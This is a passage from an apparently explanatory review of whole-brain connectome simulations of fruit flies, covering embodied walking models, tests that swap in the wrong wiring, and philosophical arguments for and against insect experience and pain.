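Only synapses in six regions of the mushroom body could change. In living flies, dopamine neurons deliver punishment signals to these regions, and most of the output neurons there promote approach. Training reduced the approach neurons' output from 103 to 37 spikes per step, while the avoidance neurons stayed at about 50. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and the turning rule began to steer the fly away from the odor. All 20 flies had reached the odor before training. Afterward, none did, and they typically came no closer than two centimeters.

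This result depends on how the researchers read the mushroom body's output and where they let its synapses weaken. When they added up the spikes of all its output neurons, instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, all 20 trained flies still reached the odor. When they kept the subtraction but let synapses weaken everywhere in the mushroom body, the flies walked past the odor without turning either way. Experiments on living flies support the design that worked, including both the opposing groups of output neurons and the location of the dopamine signal. But the avoidance comes from these design choices together with the wiring.

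At first the simulated fly did not learn anything about the odor. In associative learning, a fly should start avoiding an odor only if the odor and the punishment come together. But when the researchers gave the punishment alone, the simulated flies avoided the odor just as much as when they gave both. About two thirds of the Kenyon cells were firing even with no odor present, so the punishment weakened their synapses either way.

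The researchers traced the problem to the antennal lobe, where one class of neurons relies largely on electrical synapses, which the model lacks. The model treats these cells' chemical synapses as fully excitatory, which starts a loop of activity that never stops. When the researchers scaled these neurons' output down to 15 percent, the share of Kenyon cells responding to an odor fell from 68 percent to about 6 percent, within the range of living flies. Pairing the odor with punishment then made all 20 simulated flies avoid it, while punishment alone had no effect. The researchers chose the 15 percent by a rule they had set in advance to match real flies' smell responses, so they did not tune it to get the learning result.

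Two other models had the same fault. Muñoz Arias found that about 7,900 neurons kept themselves active until a pathway in the antennal lobe was removed. Daniel Asis, in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, used the brain of another fly and found that these cells made the responses to all odors nearly the same. After correcting this, Asis trained the model to avoid one odor, which barely changed its response to a second. The model could then learn to avoid the second odor 85.5 percent as strongly as a previously untrained model did. With a rule that also accounted for whether dopamine came before or after the odor, a simulated fly unlearned and relearned its avoidance four times in a row.

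### Who supplied the punishment

In the experiment by Minnick and colleagues, nothing harmful happened to the simulated fly. The punishment signal came from the program, which switched it on and off, rather than from the network's own dopamine neurons. The BANC contains nociceptors, including some in the abdomen, but the rule for sensory input covered only smell and vision. Asis did make 12 dopamine neurons fire, but the program triggered them too.

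The network did not generate its own reward signal either. When Asis stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons, none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward responded. Another group had reported that most of these neurons respond in the same model if the synapses are stronger, but when Asis repeated that procedure, at most 17 responded.

When an animal learns to avoid something after an injury or a shock, its own nervous system has detected the harm and treated it as bad, which is why some researchers consider certain kinds of avoidance learning evidence of pain. In these simulations, the experimenters instead decided what was bad and when. The models show that weakening a particular group of synapses can turn approach into avoidance, but they leave out the part of the process in which pain would occur, if flies feel it.

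### The central complex in a silent network

Minnick and colleagues also mapped which parts of the nervous system can activate which others. They divided it into 24 regions, made every neuron in one region at a time fire 40 times a second for three seconds, and recorded the other regions. Of the 552 pairs of different regions, 139 showed a response. Among the strongest was the mushroom body's response to smell neurons.

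Seven regions evoked no response in any other region. Four were groups of motor neurons, which is unsurprising because they send their signals to muscles. The other three were the noduli, the protocerebral bridge and a group of leftover cell types. All three belong to the central complex, the steering and compass area that one theory of insect experience treats as especially important.

The researchers' explanation is inhibition. Neurons that the model treats as inhibitory make between 71 and 100 percent of these three regions' synapses onto other regions. In a silent network, these neurons have no activity to reduce, so the method can't detect their effect. Repeating the mapping with background activity would test this explanation.

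The finding also covers only three groups, which contain 172 of the central complex's 2,931 neurons in the model. The two largest groups in the central complex, the fan-shaped body and the ellipsoid body, did evoke responses elsewhere. In the pathway tests, central complex neurons called PFL3 also changed the activity of the legs. The central complex therefore does have output in the model, and the finding doesn't show that it does little in the fly.

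The navigation results provide little evidence about the central complex, because the odor rule takes no input from it and none of the lesions targeted it. Studies of the compass circuit alone have had mixed results on how much its exact wiring matters. Liu found that a model needs the real ring-like layout to maintain a stable heading signal, whatever its settings. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, describe an earlier experiment with trained networks. The network with the real wiring kept its heading to within about 1.7 degrees and outperformed 24 of 30 rewired versions, which was not enough to establish an advantage. Training may have compensated for the poorer wiring in the rewired versions.

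### What the wiring has not produced

The simulated fly's walking pattern came from NeuroMechFly's own controller, not from the wiring. The leg motor neurons changed only the size of each leg's strides. Muñoz Arias tried to do without the controller, using motor neurons from either the BANC or the male connectome to drive simulated muscles at the joints. With each connectome, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis in five of five runs, and the legs resisted a push, as a real fly's do. But neither network could hold the body up or coordinate six legs, and the fly tipped over. Neither could keep the body stable in flight.

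Muñoz Arias suggests several reasons for the failure. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. The models have no neuromodulation and almost no electrical synapses, and the simulated body may respond to forces differently from a real one. Nobody yet knows which of these matters most, so the failure doesn't show that coordination lies outside the wiring.

The two connectomes also produced different behavior. An approaching object triggered a takeoff signal in every run of the main test with the male wiring and in none with the female wiring. Some of the differences may come from how the maps were made rather than from the flies themselves. For instance, many cells in the BANC's left visual system have no identified type, and the female fly could follow a moving pattern in only one direction. Yad and Nabila found that separate reconstructions of the compass circuit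 can differ about as much as individual flies do. Minnick and colleagues used one map of one animal, so the same experiments on another fly's connectome might give different numbers.

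## A worm's brain that walks a fly's body

Critics of Eon's virtual fly suspected that another animal's brain, connected to the same kind of body, could have passed for a fly's. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released *The digital sphinx*, a demonstration in which they connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The name comes from the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

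### How the hybrid walks

The worm is the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimeter long, has no legs and crawls by bending its body in waves. It has 302 neurons. Signals pass through the hybrid in three stages:

1. The program takes sensory readings from the fly's body and feeds them to the worm's network by random projection, which means that it mixes them in randomly chosen proportions. The input has no relation to anything a worm senses.
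2. Activity spreads through the worm's network, whose connections stay fixed throughout.
3. A decoder, which is an ordinary artificial neural network, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques (turning forces) for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

Brunton's team trained the hybrid with reinforcement learning. The training program varies the decoder's settings, scores how closely the resulting movements match those of real flies, and keeps the changes that raise the score. After training, the hybrid walked like a real fly.

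This works because the decoder needs very little from the worm. The activity of the worm's neurons depends on the fly's posture and on what happened shortly before. Each neuron mixes this information differently, and the decoder learns which combination of neurons gives the right torque at each joint. Engineers call this reservoir computing, in which a fixed network supplies the mixtures and only the decoder learns. The exact wiring matters little as long as the mixtures are varied enough. Since all the learning happened in the decoder, Brunton's team says that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, making much the same point about any network of 300 neurons.

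The team concludes that a model can reproduce an animal's behavior accurately without accurately modeling its biology. The hybrid's brain came from a worm, so its gait is not evidence that the brain works like a fly's. The same gait would be no better evidence if the brain had come from a fly.

The hybrid is not a direct test of Eon's fly, because Eon's trained leg controllers did not learn to read the connectome. But in both cases, the part that produces walking came from training, not from the wiring. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, the lead author of the 2024 brain model and now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed. He said Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. His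 description claims much less than the chief executive's "real uploaded animal", but it leaves open whether a random network would have done as well.

### What the reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews. All three reviewers found the warning useful, and one called the hybrid a memorable proof that a trained network can match an animal's output without matching its internal workings. The first reviewer wanted the warning to cover any trained model with many adjustable parameters, not only those trained by reinforcement learning.

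The same reviewer pointed out that Brunton's team never tested its claim that a random network would do equally well. The claim is plausible, but the reviewer asked the team to test it by shuffling the worm's connections, or by replacing the worm's network with a random one or some other simple system. Imitating a short stretch of walking may also be an easy task, in which case success would be little evidence about any brain.

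Two reviewers doubted that the worm's wiring was as irrelevant as the paper implies. Crawling and walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder may have converted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits into steps, much as circuits in a fly's nerve cord turn simple rhythms into coordinated leg movements. If so, the hybrid might fail at behaviors that depend less on rhythm, such as visual navigation.

The third reviewer also asked how anyone could recognize a meaningless model without knowing in advance that it was meaningless. Brunton's team knew because they had used a worm's brain. If they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly, the model might have walked just as well, but its walking would not have shown whether the fly's wiring mattered.

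### Walking and flying without a connectome

An earlier model helps with the objection about rhythm, because its controller contains no animal's wiring. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz, Turaga and colleagues built a detailed fly body with 67 parts and trained ordinary artificial networks to move it.

The walking network learned from about 13,000 short recordings of real flies, totaling 64 minutes. At each step it received readings from the body and a steering command that specified how the body's position and orientation should change. Training rewarded it for following the path and reproducing the real fly's leg movements. On 3,200 recordings not used in training, the simulated body's orientation was typically within 4 degrees of the real fly's.

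The model's gait also matched that of real flies in many details. It kept at least three legs on the ground at all times, and more when it walked slowly. It turned by taking shorter strides on the inside of the turn. It learned to make its feet stick to the ground only while they were supporting weight, although the researchers had not rewarded this. Unlike real flies, it adjusted its front legs more when turning left than when turning right.

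The network is feedforward, meaning signals pass from input to output without looping back, so it cannot produce a rhythm by itself. The stepping rhythm has to arise from the exchange between network and body, as each leg position leads to the next command. A trained controller can therefore make a fly body walk realistically without any rhythmic circuit, though the worm's rhythms may still have helped the hybrid.

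A second network learned to fly from 43 seconds of recorded flight. It made small adjustments to a built-in wingbeat and followed new flight paths with a typical error of a quarter of a millimeter. With another network processing images from the simulated eyes, the model flew through a winding trench without hitting the walls. The reviewer's guess that visual navigation would be harder for the worm hybrid may still be right, but good visual navigation doesn't require a fly's wiring either.

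Vaxenburg and colleagues did not intend their networks as exact models of the nerve cord, and they warn against reading biological meaning into the control signals for most joints. They present the body as a platform to which researchers could later attach a connectome.

### A trained network with the fly's connections

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, attached one to the same body. Their controller, FlyGM, is an artificial network with the connections of the FlyWire brain map. Each neuron has a state made up of 32 numbers in place of a voltage. The states change by the rule

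$$H_{t+1}[v] = f\big((WH_t)[v],\ \eta_v\big)$$

where $H_t$ contains the states of all the neurons at time $t$, and $W$ contains the number of synapses between each pair, with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition. Each neuron $v$ adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by $W$. A small trained network, $f$, then calculates the new state, using settings $\eta_v$ that training also adjusts for each neuron. Further trained networks convert the body's sensory readings into input for the sensory neurons, and the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. Only $W$ comes from the fly.

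FlyGM first learned by imitating Vaxenburg and colleagues' walking network, which does not use a connectome, and then improved through reinforcement learning. It walked and turned, and after separate training it also flew.

Jin and colleagues gave three other networks the same training for walking: a rewired control, a network that connected the same number of neurons completely at random, and a standard artificial network with more trainable parameters than FlyGM. They measured how far the body's orientation strayed from its target.

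| Average error in degrees | Walking straight, 2 cm per second | Turning sharply, 3 cm per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome (FlyGM) | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Fly connectome, all connections equally strong | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Standard artificial network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The fly's real wiring did best in every condition and learned faster, but the rewired and standard networks followed the same commands with errors only a few degrees larger. The real wiring made the controller more accurate, but the body could walk without it. The random network broke down in sharp turns, which is evidence that, at least for harder movements, not every network can control the body.

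The comparison also favors the connectome somewhat. FlyGM's connections varied in strength, while those in the rewired and random networks were all equally strong. When Jin and colleagues made FlyGM's connections equally strong too, its lead over the rewired network in sharp turns fell from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. The smaller lead is the better estimate of what the pattern of connections contributes.

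FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory. The same assumption made the 2024 brain model less accurate, so FlyGM probably has the wrong sign for some connections. It still controls the body well, perhaps because training compensates for these errors.

Jin and colleagues also trained a network of spiking neurons that wasn't based on a connectome, and it never learned a stable gait. They conclude that lifelike neurons can't substitute for lifelike wiring. But the standard network had the same layout and could walk, so the failure may only mean that spiking networks are harder to train.

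### Does real wiring help a network learn?

Other studies disagree about whether a fly's connections give a trained network an advantage. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of moving edges. The network with the real wiring seemed to learn much faster than one with random wiring, but both had started from settings already adapted to the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the advantage disappeared. But Dhiman compared them after only 5 or 10 training steps, and the stricter rewired versions had exchanged at most a third of their connections. The study shows how an unfair comparison can create an apparent advantage, but it can't rule out a real one in a fully trained network such as FlyGM.

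There is also evidence that the fly's wiring gives a network an advantage on tasks that no fly performs. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the connections of the male fly connectome, gave them random strengths and trained the network to add numbers with sums up to 100. It answered 93 percent of new problems correctly, compared with 68 percent for rewired versions. In one comparison on a second task, matching descriptions to sequences of touches on the legs, the network with the real wiring did better than all 20 rewired networks.

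Flies don't do written arithmetic, so the network can't have succeeded by reproducing what a fly's brain does. Some general property of the wiring probably makes the network easier to train. That property may be that about 30 percent of the real connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about half a percent in the rewired networks. FlyGM's advantage in walking could have a similar explanation, so it isn't good evidence that FlyGM controls its legs the way a fly does.

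### Replacing the brain with a wrong one

These cases show that researchers can test any embodied simulation by replacing its brain with a wrong one and seeing whether the behavior persists. The replacement could be a worm's brain, a shuffled connectome or the three-line script that Eon's critics proposed. If the behavior persists, it is not evidence that the original wiring produced it or that the model shares the fly's experiences, if flies have any.

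The meaning of the result depends on whether the builders retrain the model after the swap. Brunton's team and Jin's team trained each network for its task, so their results show what training can achieve with the wrong wiring. Minnick and colleagues ran their rewired control without training, which tests what the wiring does by itself.

A failure also needs interpreting, as in that experiment, where the network gave the steering rule only one number. Muñoz Arias concludes from this case that a swap can test only what passes through the connection between network and body.

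In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) let simulated animals with simplified fly brains evolve for 600 generations as they searched for food. Animals with shuffled wiring even ended up ahead of those with the fly's wiring. The shuffling had accidentally created shortcuts, sending about 11 percent of the smell neurons' output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 percent in the fly. The advantage largely disappeared when Park shuffled only the connections in between, and adding shortcuts to the fly's own wiring improved its performance in all ten repetitions. The outcome of a swap can therefore depend on what the shuffling happens to preserve.

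Some behaviors do pass the test, including a reflex in the simulation by Muñoz Arias that makes the legs resist a push. No trained decoder is involved. In one set of tests with the male connectome, a pushed joint moved 29 to 51 percent as far as it did with the muscles switched off, compared with 60 to 101 percent with shuffled wiring. The reflex also persisted through 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors across the two connectomes. However, with the female wiring and the simplest type of muscle, shuffled networks did as well as the real one. Steering in response to a rotating striped drum did not pass, because some shuffled networks steered similarly.

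Researchers can also look inside a model whose behavior persists after the swap, which partly answers the third reviewer's question. In a small pilot described in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila trained networks with real and shuffled wiring to remember a heading. Over 40 time steps, the most thoroughly shuffled networks did as well as the real ones, so their output alone would not have distinguished them. But activity formed a ring, as it does in a fly's compass, in all four successfully trained networks with real wiring and in none of the 12 shuffled networks.

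## The midbrain argument that insects have experience

A prominent argument for insect experience starts from what happens inside the brain and not from behavior. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insect brains do the same job as the part of the human brain that, in their view, makes basic experience possible. The argument runs as follows:

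1. In vertebrates, the midbrain and the structures connected to it build a single model of the moving body in its surroundings.
2. A brain that builds such a model has the capacity for basic experience.
3. The insect brain builds the same kind of model out of different parts.
4. Insects therefore have the capacity for basic experience.

Barron and Klein use "basic experience" to mean awareness without any reflection on it. Their conclusion is about whether insects can have experience, not what they experience, so it does not settle whether insects feel pain.

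### Merker's theory of the midbrain

The claims about vertebrates come from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. He gave the main role in human consciousness to the midbrain, a region at the top of the brainstem, and to several structures connected to it. Most theories give that role to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which evolved much later.

His theory starts from what biologists call the reafference problem. Every moving animal with good eyes has to tell its own movement apart from movement in its surroundings. When a person turns their head to the left, the image of the room sweeps to the right, just as it would if the room had moved. Each sense carries different information about how the body is moving, so combining that information in one model is more efficient and more accurate than solving the problem separately for each sense.

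In mammals, much of this work takes place in the superior colliculus, part of the roof of the midbrain. It receives spatially arranged signals from the eyes, ears and skin, along with information about balance and eye position. The hypothalamus monitors the body's needs, and other structures add what the animal has learned about the things around it. Possible actions then compete for control of the body. Merker proposes that such a system gives the animal a single perspective on the world, centered on its own body and weighted by its own needs, and that this perspective makes experience possible.

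Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, summarize the evidence from humans. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but consciousness as a whole doesn't seem to depend reliably on any part of it. Midbrain damage, by contrast, does affect the basic capacity for experience. Many general anesthetics act mainly on regions below the cortex, and renewed activity in those regions predicts when patients will emerge from anesthesia or a coma.

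Merker also drew on evidence from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cortex missing. Birch (2020) recounts in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that Merker interviewed the children's carers and analyzed thousands of their emails. The children turned toward things around them, seemed to recognize people, and reacted with apparent emotion to familiar people, such as siblings. If those reactions involve feeling, the structures below the cortex are the obvious candidates for producing it.

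### The compass and the rest of the insect brain

Insect brains look nothing like a midbrain, so Klein and Barron compare what the parts do:

| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the moving body in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Learning which things are good or bad | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signaling needs such as hunger | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
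| Settling the competition between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

The fly's heading compass shows what the central complex contributes. Suppose a fly is walking toward a bright landmark and turns 90 degrees to the left. The landmark now appears on its right, as it would if the fly had stayed still and the landmark had moved. The central complex also receives signals about the fly's own movement, which help to distinguish the two cases. The patch of activity in the compass moves a quarter of the way around the ring, and it remains if the landmark then disappears. Klein and Barron (2025) explain in *Phenomenal interface theory* that an insect can temporarily lose its outside reference and still keep a record of its heading.

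The compass is good evidence that a fly's brain tracks the body's orientation rather than only reacting to what the senses detect at that moment. But a phone also combines motion sensors with an outside reference to work out which way it is pointing, and a heading is only a single angle. Barron and Klein's argument requires the brain to combine that heading with memory and the insect's needs when deciding what the insect does.

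They have some evidence for this too. What an insect has learned about an object through its mushroom bodies influences whether the central complex steers it toward or away from that object. Hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies, so the smell of food attracts a fly only when it needs to eat. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, three regions of the central complex had no visible effect on the rest of the brain, but that method could not detect inhibition.

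Merker himself excluded insects in 2007. He relied on an older view in which the insect brain mostly gathers sensory information and local circuits in the body select the actions. Klein and Barron call this view outdated, because damage to a small area near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start any action of its own. The nerve cord can still do a great deal without the brain. A male fly that loses its head while mating keeps mating, then grooms itself normally. But the cord's ability to carry out actions does not show that it selects between them.

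Merker (2016), in *Insects join the consciousness fray*, largely accepted the correction and called the middle of the insect brain a plausible candidate. His theory requires a decision-making center within a map of the body, which lies within a map of the world, with all three using the same coordinates. He still asked for recordings to establish whether signals in the insect brain come together in this way, which the compass alone doesn't show.

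Merker also suggested a behavioral test based on absence epilepsy, in which a person stays awake but briefly acts only automatically. If insects had similar episodes, researchers could see which behaviors disappear during them. He thought this would come about as close to demonstrating insect sentience as outside observation can.

### Whether a brain can be too small

Some researchers who accept that nearly all vertebrates have experience hesitate over insects because insect brains have so few neurons. A honeybee has fewer than a million, while even a mouse has 68 million. Klein and Barron answer that having few neurons matters only if it prevents a brain from having the right organization. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, is larger than an entire bee brain, yet bees perform similar functions with clusters of a few neurons.

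Merker agrees, and compares sentience to the copying of DNA, which works the same way for a short strand as for one with millions of units. He also cites an estimate that what a person sees with one eye, without color, amounts to about 164,000 picture elements. A male fly's whole nervous system has close to that many neurons. This comparison weakens the objection that a fly has too few neurons, though it doesn't show that a fly sees anything, since its neurons also have other functions.

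### The animals that Klein and Barron exclude

The argument does not apply to every animal with a nervous system. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and actively hunt prey, but no central structure combines what their senses detect. Each sense organ affects the muscles near it, and the animal steers through the sum of these local effects. Klein and Barron think such an animal has no experience.

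In 2016 Klein and Barron excluded the nematode *C. elegans*, whose wiring Brunton's team used to drive a fly's legs, from the animals they credit with experience. It has a centralized nervous system, nociceptors and senses that monitor its internal state, and it can learn and remember. But it has no senses that locate objects in space, so it cannot represent where it is in relation to anything else. Starving nematodes move around more and spread out at random, while hungry ants and bees return to places where they found food before, even when nothing there currently signals food.

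In 2025, Klein and Barron gave a different reason for excluding nematodes, emphasizing that a nematode's drives operate mostly in parallel and inhibit one another. They argue that an insect's brain, by contrast, converts information about the world, the body and past rewards into a common form before it compares possible actions. Both reasons follow from the theory rather than from evidence about what worms experience, so a reader who rejects Merker's account of human experience has no reason to accept this boundary.

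The boundary depends on how the nervous system works, not on how the animal moves. A nematode's network would presumably not gain experience by controlling a fly's body, however realistically the body walked. Klein and Barron also exclude plants and, as far as they knew in 2016, every existing machine. A room-cleaning robot maps its surroundings and locates itself on the map, but they doubt that it does this the way a brain does.

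### Is the midbrain enough in humans?

In a commentary on the 2016 paper, the neuroscientist Brian Key called the argument's basic premise, that the midbrain is the source of awareness, false. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) sets out the case in detail. Rodents and monkeys keep most of their vision when researchers remove the superior colliculus, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex causes blindness in humans.

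The animal experiments damage Merker's theory less than they seem to. The superior colliculus is only one part of the system his theory describes, so losing it need not abolish experience. Researchers must also rely on a monkey's behavior to judge what it still sees, and Key and colleagues themselves warn against inferring experience from behavior.

Evidence from humans is a harder problem for the midbrain argument. In a condition called blindsight, some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but do better than chance when they have to guess what is there. Their midbrain is intact, so if their reports are accurate, a working midbrain is not enough for visual experience.

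Klein and Barron could reply that these people are still conscious and have lost only some of the contents of their experience, which in humans depend partly on the cortex. That reply preserves the claim about capacity. But if the human midbrain produces no visual experience without the visual cortex, it is less clear what an insect would experience with only a counterpart of the midbrain. Some other part of the insect brain would have to supply the contents.

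The evidence from children with hydranencephaly has weaknesses. These children keep varying amounts of cortex, and what remains might produce whatever experience they have. Key and colleagues note that Merker recorded impressions of five of the children but did not analyze their brain images or test their senses quantitatively. Most children with the condition die in infancy, and many responses to stimuli can occur without consciousness. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that the argument depends on an analogy with healthy children. When a healthy child smiles at a brother, an experience is normally among the causes of the smile, but nobody can check whether that is still true when most of the cortex is missing.

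Birch finds the same difficulty in the research on anesthesia. The main study that Barron and Klein cite found activity in the midbrain as people woke up, but also in a region of the cortex and in that region's connections. The researchers treated opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, but unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands, and these participants could not yet describe their experience.

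Birch thinks this problem arises for anyone who applies a theory of human consciousness to other animals. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory, planning and speech. This theory has better evidence than Merker's because researchers can ask healthy adults what they saw. But no insect has the full human system, and the theory doesn't specify which parts an animal could lack and still be conscious. Insects might meet the condition in Merker's theory, but the people whose cases could test it cannot report their experiences. The human evidence that a condition is enough for consciousness is weaker when the condition is easier for insects to satisfy.

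The case for insect experience is therefore no stronger than the case for Merker's theory. More detailed maps of the insect brain may strengthen the comparison with the midbrain, but they can't show that the midbrain produces experience in humans. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues think the study of insects can reveal a good deal about consciousness, but in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) they report that there is no agreement on what produces it even in people.

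Klein and Barron admitted in 2016 that they might be wrong and that many researchers reject Merker's theory. In their reply to the commentaries, they listed the role of the cortex among the liveliest disagreements. In one commentary, Mallatt and a coauthor mostly supported the hypothesis but wanted to modify the more controversial parts of Merker's theory.

### Whether the function is enough

Even if Merker is right about where human experience arises, it does not follow that anything with the same function has experience. Several commentators, including the biologist Shelley Adamo, doubted that the functions Klein and Barron describe are sufficient for experience. A common form of this doubt, according to Birch, is that engineers could build a robot that did everything an insect does, and few people would think it was conscious.

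Cruse and Schilling (2016) compared insects with an artificial network to which they had added several abilities. They thought the network showed some access consciousness, meaning that information in it was available for controlling what it did. They did not conclude that it had subjective experience, because nobody knows which kinds of neural activity produce such experience, and they saw the same gap in our knowledge of insects. Their objection shows that a description of what insect brains do leaves open whether insects have experience.

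Cruse and Schilling also questioned whether insects need an integrated model. An insect might find its way by following several simpler signals without combining them into one representation of its surroundings. If so, the insect brain would not do what Barron and Klein say it does, and their argument would fail even if Merker were right about humans. The compass makes it likely that flies keep some internal record of direction, but that is much less than a full model of their surroundings.

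In their reply, Klein and Barron added little about the gap between function and feeling. They think science doesn't yet have the right concepts for this problem, and prefer to keep investigating mechanisms in the meantime. In 2025 they called their earlier work a "loose generalization" of Merker's claims and proposed a more precise mechanism, the phenomenal interface.

Klein and Barron give the example of a foraging bee that has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. To compare these options, its brain must convert what it senses, what its body needs and what it remembers into a common form, then estimate the value of each action. Each estimate has several components, such as food, energy and safety, which do not simply add up to one score. The interface makes these estimates, and Klein and Barron treat the later choice between actions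 as a separate process.

They think the interface accounts for central features of experience. It distinguishes the animal's own movements from changes in the world, represents the world from the animal's position, and makes things attractive or unpleasant to that animal. Merker's version required the common form to be a map, but theirs doesn't. Dropping that requirement makes the theory easier to apply to different animals, but removes some of the specific predictions that Merker had proposed to test with recordings.

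The new theory does not close the gap that Cruse and Schilling identified. Klein and Barron acknowledge that they assume certain structures are sufficient for consciousness and then try to describe what those structures do. They compare this to early genetics, when Thomas Hunt Morgan could explain why some traits are inherited together by assuming that chromosomes carry heredity, long before anyone knew how. The comparison fairly describes a research method, but Morgan's assumption led to predictions that anyone could check by counting offspring, and there is no comparable way to count experiences in insects.

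### Key's argument that flies cannot feel pain

Key and colleagues use the same general method to argue for the opposite conclusion. They ask what kind of processing human pain requires, then look for the necessary wiring in a fly. They start from the premise that a brain can feel a stimulus only if it has information about its own processing of that stimulus. They think the brain gets this information from forward models, which are circuits that predict what another circuit will do.

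Suppose that heat activates a nociceptor. The signal $S$ passes along a sensory pathway, which produces a response $R$. A forward model outside the pathway receives a copy of $S$ and calculates a prediction of the response:

$$R^{P1} = f(S)$$

A separate region, called a comparator, receives both the prediction and the actual response. It calculates the difference between them, $R - R^{P1}$, which corrects the function $f$. The prediction also goes back into the pathway and influences what happens next.

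Key and colleagues argue that one forward model is not enough for experience, because the cerebellum uses forward models to control movement and people can be aware without a cerebellum. Their theory therefore requires a second forward model that monitors the first. It receives $S$ and information from the rest of the brain, and produces $R^{P2}$, a prediction of the first model's prediction. A comparator again calculates the error, $R^{P1} - R^{P2}$, and the brain broadcasts the result widely.

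Key and colleagues claim only that an animal without the two models cannot have a feeling. They do not explain how this last prediction becomes one. To meet their requirement, an animal would need separate regions for these jobs, suitable connections between them, and the right timing, but it would not need a cortex.

Key and colleagues begin their search in the fly larva, which bends and rolls to escape harmful heat or touch. The circuits in its nerve cord lead from nociceptors through other neurons to the muscles, with no separate circuit that predicts their output. The mushroom body is a more promising place to look. When a larva learns to avoid an odor, dopamine neurons compare the harmful stimulus with feedback from the mushroom body's output neurons, and the difference drives learning. Key and colleagues acknowledge that this is a comparator, but they argue that it is part of the pathway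 it helps to correct and does not monitor that pathway from outside. Its signal also mixes information about odor and harm, so they do not think it could represent pain alone.

In adult flies, Key and colleagues concentrate on the fan-shaped body, a part of the central complex. Electric shocks to the legs activate neurons in its lower layers. When researchers inhibited some of these neurons, flies avoided shocks less, and activating them with light made flies move away even without a shock. The same neurons help flies avoid an odor they have learned to associate with shock. Key and colleagues conclude that the fan-shaped body controls movement and does not produce pain, since people who respond to a learned warning do not feel the shock. But the neurons also respond to the actual shock, and a region that helps control avoidance could also take part in pain.

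Their stronger argument is based on the brain's connections. Several regions of the adult brain process harmful stimuli, but Key and colleagues find none that monitors the pathway from outside, and no comparator that receives a full copy of another region's output. They argue that a comparator that received signals from a different group of neurons would calculate the wrong error. They conclude that the signals simply pass back and forth between regions that control movement.

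This conclusion is only as secure as the theory behind it, a point Birch makes about Barron and Klein's conclusion. Disrupting the proposed circuits interferes with pain in people, which is evidence that human pain depends on them, but not that all pain does. Other animals might produce pain with a simpler system, which Key and colleagues would count as mere nociception because it lacks the human arrangement. Their analysis also deals mainly with harmful stimuli, so even if it is correct, it leaves open whether flies consciously see or smell anything. The paper's closing claim that there is no evidence of any experience in insects goes further than its analysis of these circuits supports.

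Flies do make some predictions about their own sensory processing. As Klein and Barron point out, when a fly turns, its brain uses a copy of the movement command to cancel the expected change in what its eyes detect. Key and colleagues could accept this without giving up their conclusion, because a single prediction about vision is neither a second model nor a model of nociception. But it shows that fly circuits can perform the basic operation, so whether flies lack the larger arrangement depends on how particular circuits are connected.

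The authors concede much of this, saying that they cannot prove insects lack experience, that their model may be deficient, and that knowledge of the insect nervous system may be incomplete. They present the argument as support for a starting assumption that insects have no experience, against those who believe there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. Some of that evidence comes from the behavior of injured flies and bees.

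Key and colleagues also worked before anyone had completed a map of an adult fly's brain. They used studies of individual pathways, research on larvae and a 2020 connectome of the central complex. Maps published since would allow a much stricter check, but the main studies of those maps had other aims, such as comparing the sexes or simulating navigation.

To check the claim, a researcher could start from the nociceptors in the BANC or the male connectome and trace their connections into the brain. The best candidate for a comparator would be a region that receives both a prediction and a copy of the pathway's output. The copy would arrive through branches of the same neurons that send the output elsewhere. A connectome shows such branches, but not whether the region subtracts one signal from the other. Testing that would require recordings from living flies.

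## Injured flies and bees: from nociception to pain

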